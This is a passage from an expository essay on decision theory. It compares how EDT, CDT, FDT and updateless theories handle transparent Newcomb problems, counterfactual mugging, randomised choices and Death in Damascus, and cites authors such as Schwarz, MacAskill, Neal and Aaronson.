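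Many people would pay the driver and yet take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from how the stories are told, since one emphasizes a visible pile of money and the other a painful death, with a hint of betraying one's rescuer. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But avoiding betrayal could also justify paying, because someone who cares about keeping promises has a reason to pay the driver that an agent who wants only money lacks.

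In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class reasoned as EDT does. The others argued that committing to one box makes the million likely, and after some discussion many of them accepted that this also supports taking one box when both are transparent. Schwarz agrees that a rational agent would bind itself to one box if it could do so before the prediction. But he says an agent that has bound itself no longer decides anything when the time comes and only carries out the plan.

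### Setting the observation aside

FDT differs from CDT in counting logical as well as causal dependence, and in not updating on what the agent has seen. To find out which difference matters here, MacDermott and colleagues define theories that have only one of them. *Updateless CDT* chooses the rule π that maximises E[U | do(π)] in an ordinary causal graph, without updating on the observation. *Updateful FDT* uses the logical graph but chooses an act after updating on the observation. They also define an updateless EDT, which conditions on the rule.

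| Theory | Original Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, all three updateless theories recommend taking one box and all three updateful theories recommend taking both, whether or not they include logical dependence. An updateless CDT agent can treat the link between its rule and the forecast as ordinary causation, because the predictor examined the agent. Updateful FDT includes logical dependence and still recommends taking both boxes. Logical dependence does matter in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, where updateless CDT recommends defecting.

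To produce this result, an agent has to choose a rule instead of an act and also set aside what it has seen. If it compared rules while keeping "the box is full" in the calculation, it would value the one-boxing rule at $1,000,000 and the two-boxing rule at $1,001,000, and take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues found it hard to construct any reasonable problem in which such an agent would behave differently from one that chose acts. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this case still refers to the full box, but their sums include the cases in which the box is empty.

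In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) use "policy selection" to mean comparing whole mappings from observations to acts. They explain that such theories are called updateless because the agent picks a mapping before it updates on its observations. They trace the idea to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009 and mention a similar proposal by Christopher Meacham from 2010.

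"Before" here describes the order of the calculation, not when it takes place. An updateless agent may do all its thinking after seeing the million. It chooses the best rule using the probabilities it would have had without looking, then does what that rule prescribes for someone who sees a full box. It therefore acts as it would have committed itself to act in advance, without having needed the foresight to make that commitment.

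### Forecasting the act or the rule

Some versions of the problem have a simpler predictor. In Schwarz's version, the predictor puts the million in the box if it forecasts that the participant will take one box, whatever the participant sees. This causes no trouble when the box is opaque, but when it is transparent, the participant sees contents that depend on the forecast, and seeing them can change the choice that was forecast.

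An agent who can see inside the second box has four possible rules. For each rule, we can ask whether any prediction of the agent's act would come true.

| Agent's rule | Act if the predictor fills the box | Act if the predictor leaves it empty | Forecasts that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | One box | One box | "One box" |
| Always take both | Both boxes | Both boxes | "Both boxes" |
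| One box if full, both if empty | One box | Both boxes | Either |
| Both if full, one box if empty | Both boxes | One box | Neither |

The last rule makes a correct forecast impossible, however skilled the predictor is. If the predictor forecasts one box, it fills the second box and the agent takes both. If it forecasts both boxes, it leaves the second box empty and the agent takes only the second box. Everitt and colleagues call an agent with this rule a "paradox-lover". We therefore cannot assume an accurate forecast of the act in a problem that includes such an agent.

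The third rule has the opposite difficulty, because either forecast would come true. The story therefore doesn't determine whether the agent finds a million or nothing, so the rule has no definite expected payoff to compare with those of other rules.

These difficulties do not depend on any view about causation. A group of paradox-lovers would falsify even the purely statistical claim that the box is full in 99% of the cases where people take one box and empty in 99% of the cases where they take both. In Wolpert and Benford's analysis of the original problem, Realist assumed that the agent could set the probability of each choice given each forecast. An agent who sees the contents can do that, so nobody can also guarantee that the predictor will forecast the act accurately.

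Meacham avoids the problem by forbidding agents to follow such rules. Drescher, and later Yudkowsky and Soares, instead have the predictor forecast only what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Every rule in the table then has a definite result. The predictor fills the box for the first and third rules and leaves it empty for the others. The paradox-lover finds the box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing. The forecast that the paradox-lover would take both boxes if it were full is correct.

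MacDermott and colleagues generalise this. A problem in which the agent sees a forecast is well defined if the forecast depends on the agent's rule and not on the act. One may then choose any probabilities for the forecast given the rule, and for the act given what the agent sees, without creating a loop in the graph. There would be a loop if the forecast depended on the act while the act depended on the forecast.

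This solution makes the predictor's record harder to check. When the predictor forecasts that someone would take both boxes after seeing both full, it leaves the second box empty, so nobody finds out what that person would have done if it had been full. To test such forecasts, an experimenter would have to fill the second box for some of these people anyway.

### Looking into the opaque box

Everitt and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which the box is opaque but the agent may look inside before choosing. They use it to compare two ways of applying EDT to a series of acts. *Action-based* EDT conditions on each act as the agent comes to it. *Policy-based* EDT conditions at once on everything the agent would do in the future, including in situations that may never arise. Both versions update on what the agent has already seen. The values below assume that the predictor is 99% accurate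 and that the box initially has an even chance of being full.

| Plan | Action-based EDT | Policy-based EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if it is full | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
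| Look, take one box only if it is empty | $500,500 | $500,500 | $500,500 |

The two versions of EDT differ only in the first two rows. Looking gives no evidence about the contents, so an action-based agent expects a 50% chance of finding the million. A policy-based agent counts its later choice as evidence before it looks, so the chance is 99% if it plans to take one box and 1% if it plans to take both. But it can't carry out a plan to look and then take one box, because once it sees what is in the box, it would take both to get $1,000 more. Both kinds of EDT agent therefore choose to take one box without looking. A CDT agent intends to take both boxes either way, so it doesn't mind whether it looks.

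By its own calculations, an action-based EDT agent would pay up to $489,000 to avoid a free look at the contents, and a policy-based one up to $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious fault in EDT, since economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. An FDT agent has no reason to pay to avoid looking, because it would take one box whether or not it looked, as long as the predictor forecasts its rule.

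The last two rows show a problem with having the predictor forecast acts. The paradox-lover's $500,500 is the average of $1,001,000 and nothing, and the forecast is wrong in both outcomes, even though the model sets the predictor's accuracy at 99%. The agent who takes one box only if it is full gets the average of $1,000,000 and $1,000, and the forecast is right in both cases.

The two versions of EDT recommend different acts in another of Everitt and colleagues' examples. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and may also make them ill. The agent can pay a doctor to remove it. If it doesn't, it may later meet a kitten, which infected agents are more likely to pet. The agent already knows that it would not pet one. A policy-based agent takes this as evidence that it is healthy even before it meets a kitten. It values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and going at −4, so it skips the doctor. An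 action-based agent would draw that conclusion only on meeting a kitten. It values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it goes to the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT does not divide in this way. Setting future acts from outside reveals nothing about the hidden state of the world, so a CDT agent gets the same values whether it intervenes on its next act or on all its later ones. MacDermott and colleagues find that choosing a rule changes what CDT recommends, but the two results are compatible because the interventions differ. Everitt and colleagues set the acts themselves, one after another, which cuts each act off from its causes. MacDermott and colleagues change the rule that the predictor examined, so the forecast changes too.

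### A coin before everything else

In the transparent problem, the agent's rule affects what it gets to see. An agent disposed to take one box from a full pair sees a full pair 99% of the time. Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, removed this influence by letting a coin determine what the agent sees. (The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar puzzle by someone named Korff in 2007.)

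A completely honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent first hears of this arrangement when Omega appears, announces that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. The agent will never meet Omega again.

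Before the toss, a rule of paying on tails is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a rule of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

Paying can be the better rule even if Omega's predictions are imperfect. If Omega predicts either kind of agent correctly with probability R, the expected value is R × $5,000 − $50 for the paying rule and (1 − R) × $5,000 for the refusing rule. Paying is better when R is above 0.505. At 90% accuracy, the paying rule is worth $4,450 and the refusing rule $500.

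LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives the main theories' recommendations. After seeing tails, a CDT agent refuses to pay because paying has no good effects, and an EDT agent refuses because paying is not evidence of anything good. Agents who follow updateless decision theory or FDT pay. On MacDermott and colleagues' definitions, updateless CDT also recommends paying, because the agent's rule affects the forecast through ordinary causation.

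Paying Omega is harder to defend than leaving the thousand in the transparent box. The transparent one-boxer nearly always leaves with a million, while the agent who pays Omega on tails gets nothing, however reliable Omega is. If the predictor in the transparent problem were infallible, nobody would take both boxes when both were full, whereas an agent can refuse an infallible Omega on tails because Omega will have forecast the refusal.

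*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a card game to illustrate that the opponent need not be a near-perfect predictor. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. They play only once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks.

Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if her rule is to show Low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is High, and a High card will cost her $1. Her average loss is then $0.50. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she always loses $0.25. Hiding is the better rule, even though it costs her $0.25 whenever she holds a Low card. Holding a Low card corresponds to seeing tails, and hiding it corresponds to paying Omega. Card players who bluff know that how they play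 a good hand affects what an opponent can infer when they hold a bad one.

### What "before the toss" means

Nesov's coin is deterministic, and he adds that it lands tails in nearly all the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum physics describe. The agent therefore cannot justify paying by saying that the coin could have landed heads, or that the $100 earns $10,000 for a counterpart in another world. Heads was possible only in the sense that the agent did not yet know the coin would land tails.

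A later version replaces the coin with a digit of π. Omega asks for $100 because the ten-thousandth digit is even, and says it would have paid $10,000 to an agent that pays when asked if the digit had been odd. An agent that cannot calculate the digit in its head might have given odd and even equal chances, so the paying rule again looks worth $4,950. But there was never a time when the digit could have turned out odd. If the agent should pay here too, the earlier point of view that matters is its state of knowledge before it learned the digit.

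It is hard to say how much an updateless agent should ignore. It could ignore the coin's result, the digits of π, or everything it has ever learned. According to *Embedded Agency*, updateless decision theory "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". Real agents think of new possibilities over time, so an agent's earlier self may never have considered the situation it now faces.

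### Paying after the coin has landed

The case against paying starts from the agent's certainty about everything relevant once it has seen tails. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill uses the name Guaranteed Payoffs for the principle that an agent who is certain what state the world is in, and what each act would yield, should choose the act that yields most. Paying Omega violates this principle, and so does leaving the thousand in the transparent box.

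In MacAskill's best-known example, an agent must take one of two boxes and can see a bomb in the left one. Taking the left box means burning slowly to death, while taking the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long gone, put the bomb there because it predicted that the agent would take the right box. It errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent will never meet another predictor, or anyone else. MacAskill points out that CDT and EDT recommend the right box, while FDT recommends the left one.

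FDT's defenders reply that an agent disposed to take the left box would almost certainly never see a bomb. Before the prediction, that disposition carries a one in 10²⁴ risk of death and otherwise saves $100. It is the better bet unless dying is as bad as losing about $10²⁶, and people accept much larger risks for much less than $100. FDT's defenders can also say that Guaranteed Payoffs assumes the point in dispute, that the agent should evaluate acts by what it knows now. This is a fair account of why the disposition is a good one to have, but it is less persuasive as advice to someone looking at the bomb, who already knows that the one in 10²⁴ error has happened.

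Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Under FDT, a victim who could avoid ruin by paying $1 should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive demands. Schwarz answers that this victim has already received one, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option. He calls FDT's recommendation insane but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

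But people often do think they should pay for a lost gamble that was good when someone made it. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a prize company selling its last two $100 tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Several readers thought you owed it to him. Others replied that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and want to encourage such favours, and that Bob did not base his purchase on a prediction of whether you would repay him. Nesov's rules exclude all the ordinary reasons for repaying Bob, so the analogy supports paying Omega only if some obligation remains without those reasons.

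A bet on a coin can resemble counterfactual mugging more closely. Suppose a predictor offers two dollars to your one on a fair toss, and neither of you can force the other to pay. If you win, the predictor pays only if it forecast that you would pay after losing. An agent who would pay after losing expects to gain $0.50. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs won't pay after losing, so it can't collect after winning and gains nothing from a bet in its favour. It would pay beforehand for a way to bind itself, just as an agent who expected to refuse Omega would pay up to $4,950 for a way to commit to accepting.

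Yudkowsky and Soares think this counts against any theory with such a result. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to perform the act without the binding, which saves the cost and doesn't require foresight. A CDT agent asked which decision theory to use in future problems would also choose something other than CDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a correct theory of rationality would recommend its own removal. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence. They hold that it can be rational to adopt a plan now and rational to abandon it later, because the circumstances have changed.

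Omega's deal also has a symmetrical version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 every time, and one that always refuses gets nothing. An agent that updates on the coin and treats its two responses as unrelated will refuse, so it does worse however the coin lands, and bad luck can't explain the difference.

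This does not settle Nesov's original case. In the symmetrical game, if an agent's responses to heads and tails come from the same reasoning, paying on tails goes along with a disposition to pay on heads, which earns the agent $10,000 in the actual world. Someone could pay for that reason without caring what would have happened on heads. That person can consistently pay in the symmetrical game and refuse in Nesov's, where paying on tails earns nothing.

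### Which agents do better

Defenders of FDT argue mainly that its followers get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among agents who see two full boxes, those who take both are $1,000 richer, and the same is true among agents who see an empty second box. Among agents who see tails, those who refuse to pay are $100 richer. FDT agents do better only when the comparison also counts how their rule affects which situations they face. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent should count that effect, but he thinks what the agent should do once it is in the situation is a different question.

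Even the engineer's answer depends on which predictors are about. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million in an opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes when facing the demon, but those who would have taken one box in the original problem usually find the opaque one empty. With 99% accuracy throughout, the payoffs are:

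| Disposition in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's Revenge | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,500 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 | $501,000 |

If the two situations are equally likely, the predictors' effects cancel out and two-boxers keep a $500 advantage. Schwarz sees no reason to think either is more likely. A reader of his post reasonably objected that in everyday life people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy and hardly ever reward those they expect to be untrustworthy. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, fairness and their reputations, which can give a CDT agent enough reason to be trustworthy.

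Nesov's readers found the same weakness in counterfactual mugging. One of them invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose an agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Following a rule of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 on average, and following a rule of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better rule only if p is below about 0.33.

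An agent whom Omega has just asked for $100 knows that it has met Omega and not No-mega, and some readers thought it absurd for the agent to keep using its old probabilities after learning this. But if the agent may update on having met Omega, it needs a reason not to update on the coin as well, and an agent who updates on both keeps the $100. Others replied that No-mega is no more likely than another being who rewards payers, so both can be ignored. This defence depends on judging the probabilities of beings nobody has met, and an agent who thought No-mega sufficiently more likely than the other being would be right to refuse by updateless standards.

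*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the updateless recommendations without claiming that they maximise anything from the agent's present point of view. It describes paying Omega as cooperation with one's past self, which is a reason from outside decision theory. On this view, CDT may be right that paying after tails does the agent no good, but the agent still has a reason to pay, much as a person may have a reason to keep a promise that has become a burden. A critic will ask why an agent who made no promise, and had never heard of Omega when the coin was tossed, owes its past self $100.

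## Newcomb's problem when the chooser tosses a coin

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses the coin. In Newcomb's problem, the participant could toss a coin to decide whether to take one box or both. More generally, suppose the participant uses a random device that selects one box with probability p and both boxes with probability 1 − p. A fair coin gives p = 0.5. A ten-sided die gives p = 0.8 if the participant takes one box on a roll of 1 to 8 and both on a 9 or 10. Always taking one box is p = 1, and always taking both is p = 0. The large prize is hidden again, and the participant uses the device after the predictor has filled the boxes.

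### What the predictor can foresee

The causal graph now needs a node for p, which the participant chooses, and a node for the die. Arrows run from the participant's decision rule to p, and from p and the die to the act. The rest of the graph is unchanged, except that the arrows into the prediction depend on what the predictor can foresee.

| What the predictor foresees | What influences the act | What influences the prediction |
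|---|---|---|
| The outcome of the roll | p and the die | The decision rule and the die |
| Only p | p and the die | The decision rule |
| Neither | p and the die | Something unrelated to either |

A roll that happens after the prediction cannot cause it. If the predictor foresees the outcome, the die's node must stand for earlier conditions that already fix how the die will land. Many computer random number generators work this way, because anyone who knows the starting value can reproduce the whole sequence. Mental substitutes for a die may be predictable too. Neal mentions a participant who takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. Few people know this sum until they work it out, so the result seems random to the participant, but a predictor who could simulate their thoughts might foresee it. People are also bad at behaving randomly. In *PHYS771 Lecture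 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a simple program he wrote that guessed which of two keys people would press next and was right about 70% of the time.

If the predictor foresees how every toss will land, the prediction always matches the choice. A chooser who takes one box with probability p then gets $1,000,000 with probability p and $1,000 otherwise, so tossing a coin is no better than simply taking one box.

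If the predictor foresees neither the outcome nor p, the chance of a full box is the same for every p. EDT, CDT and FDT then all recommend p = 0, because lowering p only makes the participant more likely to collect the extra $1,000.

The theories disagree when the predictor can work out p from the participant's rule but cannot foresee the roll. The roll is then a random input between the decision and the act, and it has no connection with the prediction. For a participant who knows p,

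P(full | one box, p) = P(full | both boxes, p) = P(full | p)

A participant who lets a die choose for her is in effect running a randomised trial on herself. Once she knows p, conditioning on the act and intervening on it give the same result.

MacDermott and colleagues model an agent who randomises as following a deterministic rule that takes the roll as an input, so p is the probability of a roll for which the rule selects one box. A predictor who knows the rule but not the roll can foresee only p. In this model, the roll is also an observation, like seeing the million in the transparent box.

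### Three rules for filling the box

The usual story does not specify how the predictor should treat a participant with p = 0.8. Several authors have added a rule for such cases. Below, the predictor knows p exactly but cannot foresee the roll.

Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise consciously. He counted as randomising both tossing a coin and basing the choice on whether the next object one sees is blue. A randomiser can then win only the $1,000 in the transparent box, and only by taking both boxes, which happens with probability 1 − p, so randomising is even worse than taking both boxes outright.

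Aaronson's predictor puts the million in the box with probability p. Since the participant's die and the predictor's filling of the box are independent, the expected payoff is

p² × $1,000,000 + p(1 − p) × $1,001,000 + (1 − p)² × $1,000

The remaining possibility, in which the participant takes only an empty box, pays nothing. The sum simplifies to

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

The average is the same as when the predictor foresees every roll, although the participant can now also get $1,001,000 or nothing. This average is highest at p = 1, and Aaronson concludes that randomness does not change the nature of the paradox. In the comments on his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, he adds that quantum randomness in the brain would not change it either, because the predictor needs to know only the probabilities of the participant's choices.

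Aaronson's predictor gives up some accuracy to get this result. If participants take one box with probability p = 0.8, its forecast matches their act with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, whereas always forecasting one box would be right 80% of the time. Neal points out that the accuracy falls to its minimum of one half when participants toss fair coins.

A predictor that wants to be right as often as possible will instead forecast whichever act is more likely. It therefore follows a threshold rule, filling the box if p is above one half and leaving it empty otherwise. For any p above one half, the participant can expect

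$1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

which is more than the $1,000,000 from always taking one box. The payoff approaches $1,000,500 as p falls towards one half, but there is no best p, because 0.505 is better than 0.51, 0.501 is better still, and so on. Aaronson's conclusion therefore depends on his rule.

| Probability p of taking one box | Nozick's rule | Aaronson's rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
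| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.8 | $200 | $800,200 | $1,000,200 |
| 0.51 | $490 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 |
| 0.2 | $800 | $200,800 | $800 |
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent who conditions on p uses the values in this table, and so does an FDT agent, who intervenes on the rule that yields p. Both choose p = 1 under Nozick's and Aaronson's rules, and a p just above one half under the threshold rule. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability f to the box already being full, so each p is worth f × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000. The CDT agent therefore chooses p = 0 under all three rules.

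The extra money under the threshold rule is easy to lose, because it is always less than $500 and an additional 0.05% chance of finding the box empty would cancel it. Real predictors would find it hardest to classify people whose p is close to one half. The predictor can also reduce the gain by raising the threshold. If it fills the box only when p is above 0.9995, randomising gains less than 50 cents.

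### Two groups of randomisers

Neal uses an example with randomised choices to show that a participant may know more about the forecast than the predictor's accuracy suggests. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly but cannot foresee anyone's roll, so it forecasts one box for everyone in the first group and both boxes for everyone in the second.

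Out of 100 participants, about 50 take one box, and 40 of these have p = 0.8. About 50 take both boxes, and 40 of these have p = 0.2. The predictor thus predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers correctly. To an outside observer, this looks like an ordinary Newcomb problem with R = 0.8. But a participant who has decided on p = 0.8 can work out that the predictor forecast one box and that the opaque box is full, and she learns nothing more about the box from her roll.

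| What the agent knows | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the figures for the whole population | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| That her own p is 0.8 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| That her own p is 0.2 | $0 | $1,000 |

Across the population, one-boxers leave with about four times as much as two-boxers, but among people with the same p, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It occurs because most one-boxers have p = 0.8, and everyone with that p has a full box.

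The example satisfies Neal's requirement that the predictor be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers as seen from outside. It fails his further requirement about the participant's own beliefs. Let C mean that the forecast is correct, and let B be everything the participant knows. Neal requires that

P(C | one box, B) = P(C | both boxes, B) = R

B includes private facts about the participant, such as that she hated her decision theory course or initially feels inclined to take one box. It also includes any decision to randomise. For a participant who knows her p is 0.8, the forecast is certain to be correct if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both, so the two probabilities are 1 and 0. Neal allows small departures from R in realistic cases, but this one is far too large. Even a participant with p = 0.999 would know that the forecast was wrong if she took both boxes, provided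 the predictor forecasts one box for everyone with that p.

Neal suggests a weaker condition for problems that allow randomising:

P(C | B) = R

The participant with p = 0.8 meets this condition, because before rolling she expects the forecast to be correct with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. But the weaker condition does not justify EDT's usual calculation, which needs the probability of a full box given each act. An EDT agent who knows her own p can believe that the predictor is 80% accurate in this sense and still have no reason to prefer one box.

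### Choosing p and choosing the act

EDT can therefore recommend opposite choices to a participant depending on what she conditions on. If she compares the two values of p in Neal's example, 0.8 is worth $1,000,200 and 0.2 is worth $800, so she should choose 0.8, which will probably make her take one box. If she has already chosen p = 0.8 and now compares the acts, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

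The conflict also arises under Aaronson's rule. EDT recommends p = 1 if the agent conditions on p. But an agent who has settled on p = 0.8 thinks the box is full with probability 0.8 whatever the die shows, so she values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $801,000.

What she still controls determines whether she is choosing p or choosing the act. Suppose she sets a dial to p and leaves, and a machine then rolls the die and takes the boxes for her. She cannot choose the act, so an EDT agent in her position should compare settings of the dial. The act's value given a known setting is irrelevant to her choice.

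If she rolls the die and takes the boxes herself, she must decide again after the roll. Suppose she rolls a 3, which means she should take one box. If she reasons that the box is full because her p is 0.8, she will take both. But she would reason the same way after any roll, so her p was really 0, and a predictor who understood her rule would have left the box empty. She is like the person in the toxin puzzle who cannot intend to drink because she expects to change her mind. An EDT agent who knows that she will reconsider cannot use the die.

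An FDT agent can use the die because she evaluates the whole function from rolls to acts and does not update on having rolled a 3. She leaves the thousand behind when both boxes are transparent for the same reason: she does not update on what she sees. The roll gives no evidence about the contents of the opaque box, whereas looking into a transparent box shows exactly what it contains. An EDT agent abandons the die because she knows her own rule and can work out from it what the predictor did.

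The same reasoning applies to people who choose without randomizing. Someone who has firmly decided to take one box has p = 1, and if the predictor reads p reliably, she can infer that the box is full and that taking both would pay $1,000 more. This is close to the tickle defence, which Huttegger revised, except that the agent reasons from her own decision instead of from beliefs and desires she discovers by introspection.

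Neal discusses a dispute that suggests how EDT's defenders might respond. John Pollock imagined a gene that influences people's choices in Newcomb's problem and that the predictor uses to forecast them. He argued that anyone who learned which variant they had should take both boxes, so people who do not know should take both as well. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that people face different problems before and after the test, because their act is evidence about the box only before they know the result. This reply is reasonable for a genetic test, which gives people information from outside. It fits p less well, because a participant learns p by deciding on it, and if she then keeps deliberating, she will want to change her decision.

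Reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error, can run into the same difficulty. Some keep an estimate of the average reward from each act and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that such a program can settle on a policy only if every act the policy selects is optimal given that policy. They call such policies ratifiable.

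This rules out one-boxing. If a predictor follows Aaronson's rule and the program currently has p = 0.99, the program will receive about $990,000 on average when it takes one box and $991,000 when it takes both, so it will come to estimate a higher value for taking both. Taking both also pays $1,000 more at every other p, so the program cannot settle on p = 1, even though that policy earns the most. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the work of Bell and colleagues as a reason to develop agents that evaluate policies more directly.

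### Whether to forbid the coin

Nozick's rule avoids most of these complications by making randomisation unprofitable. Neal calls the rule an "unmotivated restriction". People commonly randomise in games, and he thinks penalising them for it here is as odd as leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms to decide.

Nozick's rule also makes the contents of the opaque box depend on how the participant chooses, whereas in the original problem they depend only on what the predictor expects the participant to do. Suppose one participant intends to take one box but has a one in a thousand chance of taking both by accident, while another uses a random device to create the same chance. The predictor puts a million dollars in the first participant's opaque box and nothing in the second's, although it expects the same behaviour from both. It is also unclear whether choosing by adding up the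 digits of a phone number would count as randomising.

Nozick's rule protects the premise that the predictor is highly accurate, which could not hold for people who toss coins that it cannot foresee. A thought experiment may exclude behaviour that would change its subject. But Aaronson's rule protects the premise nearly as well without penalising a method of choosing. Under his rule, EDT and FDT recommend p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so participants who follow any of the three theories have no reason to use a die, and the predictor is no less accurate about them.

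Neal thinks most discussions can ignore randomisers, because the usual arguments favour one act or the other, and someone who finds the two equally good can pick either. Under the threshold rule, one-boxers can gain by randomising, but by less than $500. Randomising can also help very slightly if the predictor relies on several imperfect simulations of the participant. It matters much more if the predictor is hostile and tries to put the money wherever the participant will not look.

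## Death in Damascus and the adversarial offer: a coin the predictor cannot foresee

In Death in Damascus, the predictor uses the forecast against the agent. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The terrified man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised because their appointment was in Aleppo. According to *Death in Damascus*, a web page that reproduces the passage, Gibbard and Harper credited a version of the story in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*.

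To turn the story into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death has an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book names the city where that person will be. If survival is worth 10, death is worth 0 and travel is free, the payoffs are:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
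| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

In Death in Damascus, as in Newcomb's problem, the act and the forecast have a common cause, and neither influences the other. But neither act dominates. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates, so a CDT agent can choose it without estimating what is in the opaque box. To choose a city, the agent needs a probability that Death is in Damascus, and its best evidence of where Death is comes from what it is about to do.

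### Why the advice reverses

Suppose Death never errs and the agent thinks it is 70% likely to stay in Damascus. The agent then gives Death a 70% chance of being there, so staying is worth 3, going to Aleppo is worth 7, and CDT recommends Aleppo. But if the agent comes to think it is 80% likely to go to Aleppo, the value of going falls to 2 and that of staying rises to 8. Once the agent is certain it will choose either city, it prefers the other. Decision theorists call this *decision instability*.

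EDT's advice is stable. Going to either city is conclusive evidence that Death is there, so both are worth 0 and the agent is indifferent. If the camel costs anything, the agent stays. FDT gives the same advice, because Death's forecast depends on the agent's decision rule.

A CDT agent who acts on its first calculation can be badly wrong about its chance of survival. In an example from the Alignment Forum's article *Death in Damascus*, the agent initially thinks there is only a 0.01% chance that it will travel to Aleppo. It concludes that Death is almost certainly in Damascus, so it flees to Aleppo with 99.99% confidence that it will survive, although its real chance is zero. A bookmaker could sell this agent a $1 ticket that pays $11 if it survives.

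Many causal decision theorists therefore want the agent to keep deliberating, as in Skyrms's model. Solomon (2025) describes the steps in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*. The agent calculates the value of each act, becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose the better one, and revises its beliefs about where Death is. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, a state called equilibrium. If both cities are still possible choices then, they must be equally good. With the payoffs above, the agent ends up evenly divided between the cities and values each at 5.

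*Cheating Death in Damascus* gives an example in which life is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. An agent who starts out 90% sure of staying values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899, so it becomes more inclined to flee. Levinstein and Soares calculate that deliberation ends when the probability of staying is 0.5005, at which point both acts are worth $499.50.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what the agent should do next. James Joyce allows it to go to either city. Frank Arntzenius thinks that at this point CDT settles only what the agent should believe. Harper held that the agent should choose at random with the equilibrium probabilities. Levinstein and Soares object that on Joyce's view an agent may pay $1 to flee while knowing that it will die in Aleppo.

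Isaac Levi rejected the whole approach because he thought people cannot assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. But the instability does not depend on such probabilities. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu points out that an agent can suppose it has decided to stay. On that supposition, Death is almost certainly in Damascus, and Aleppo looks better.

### Deliberation under EDT

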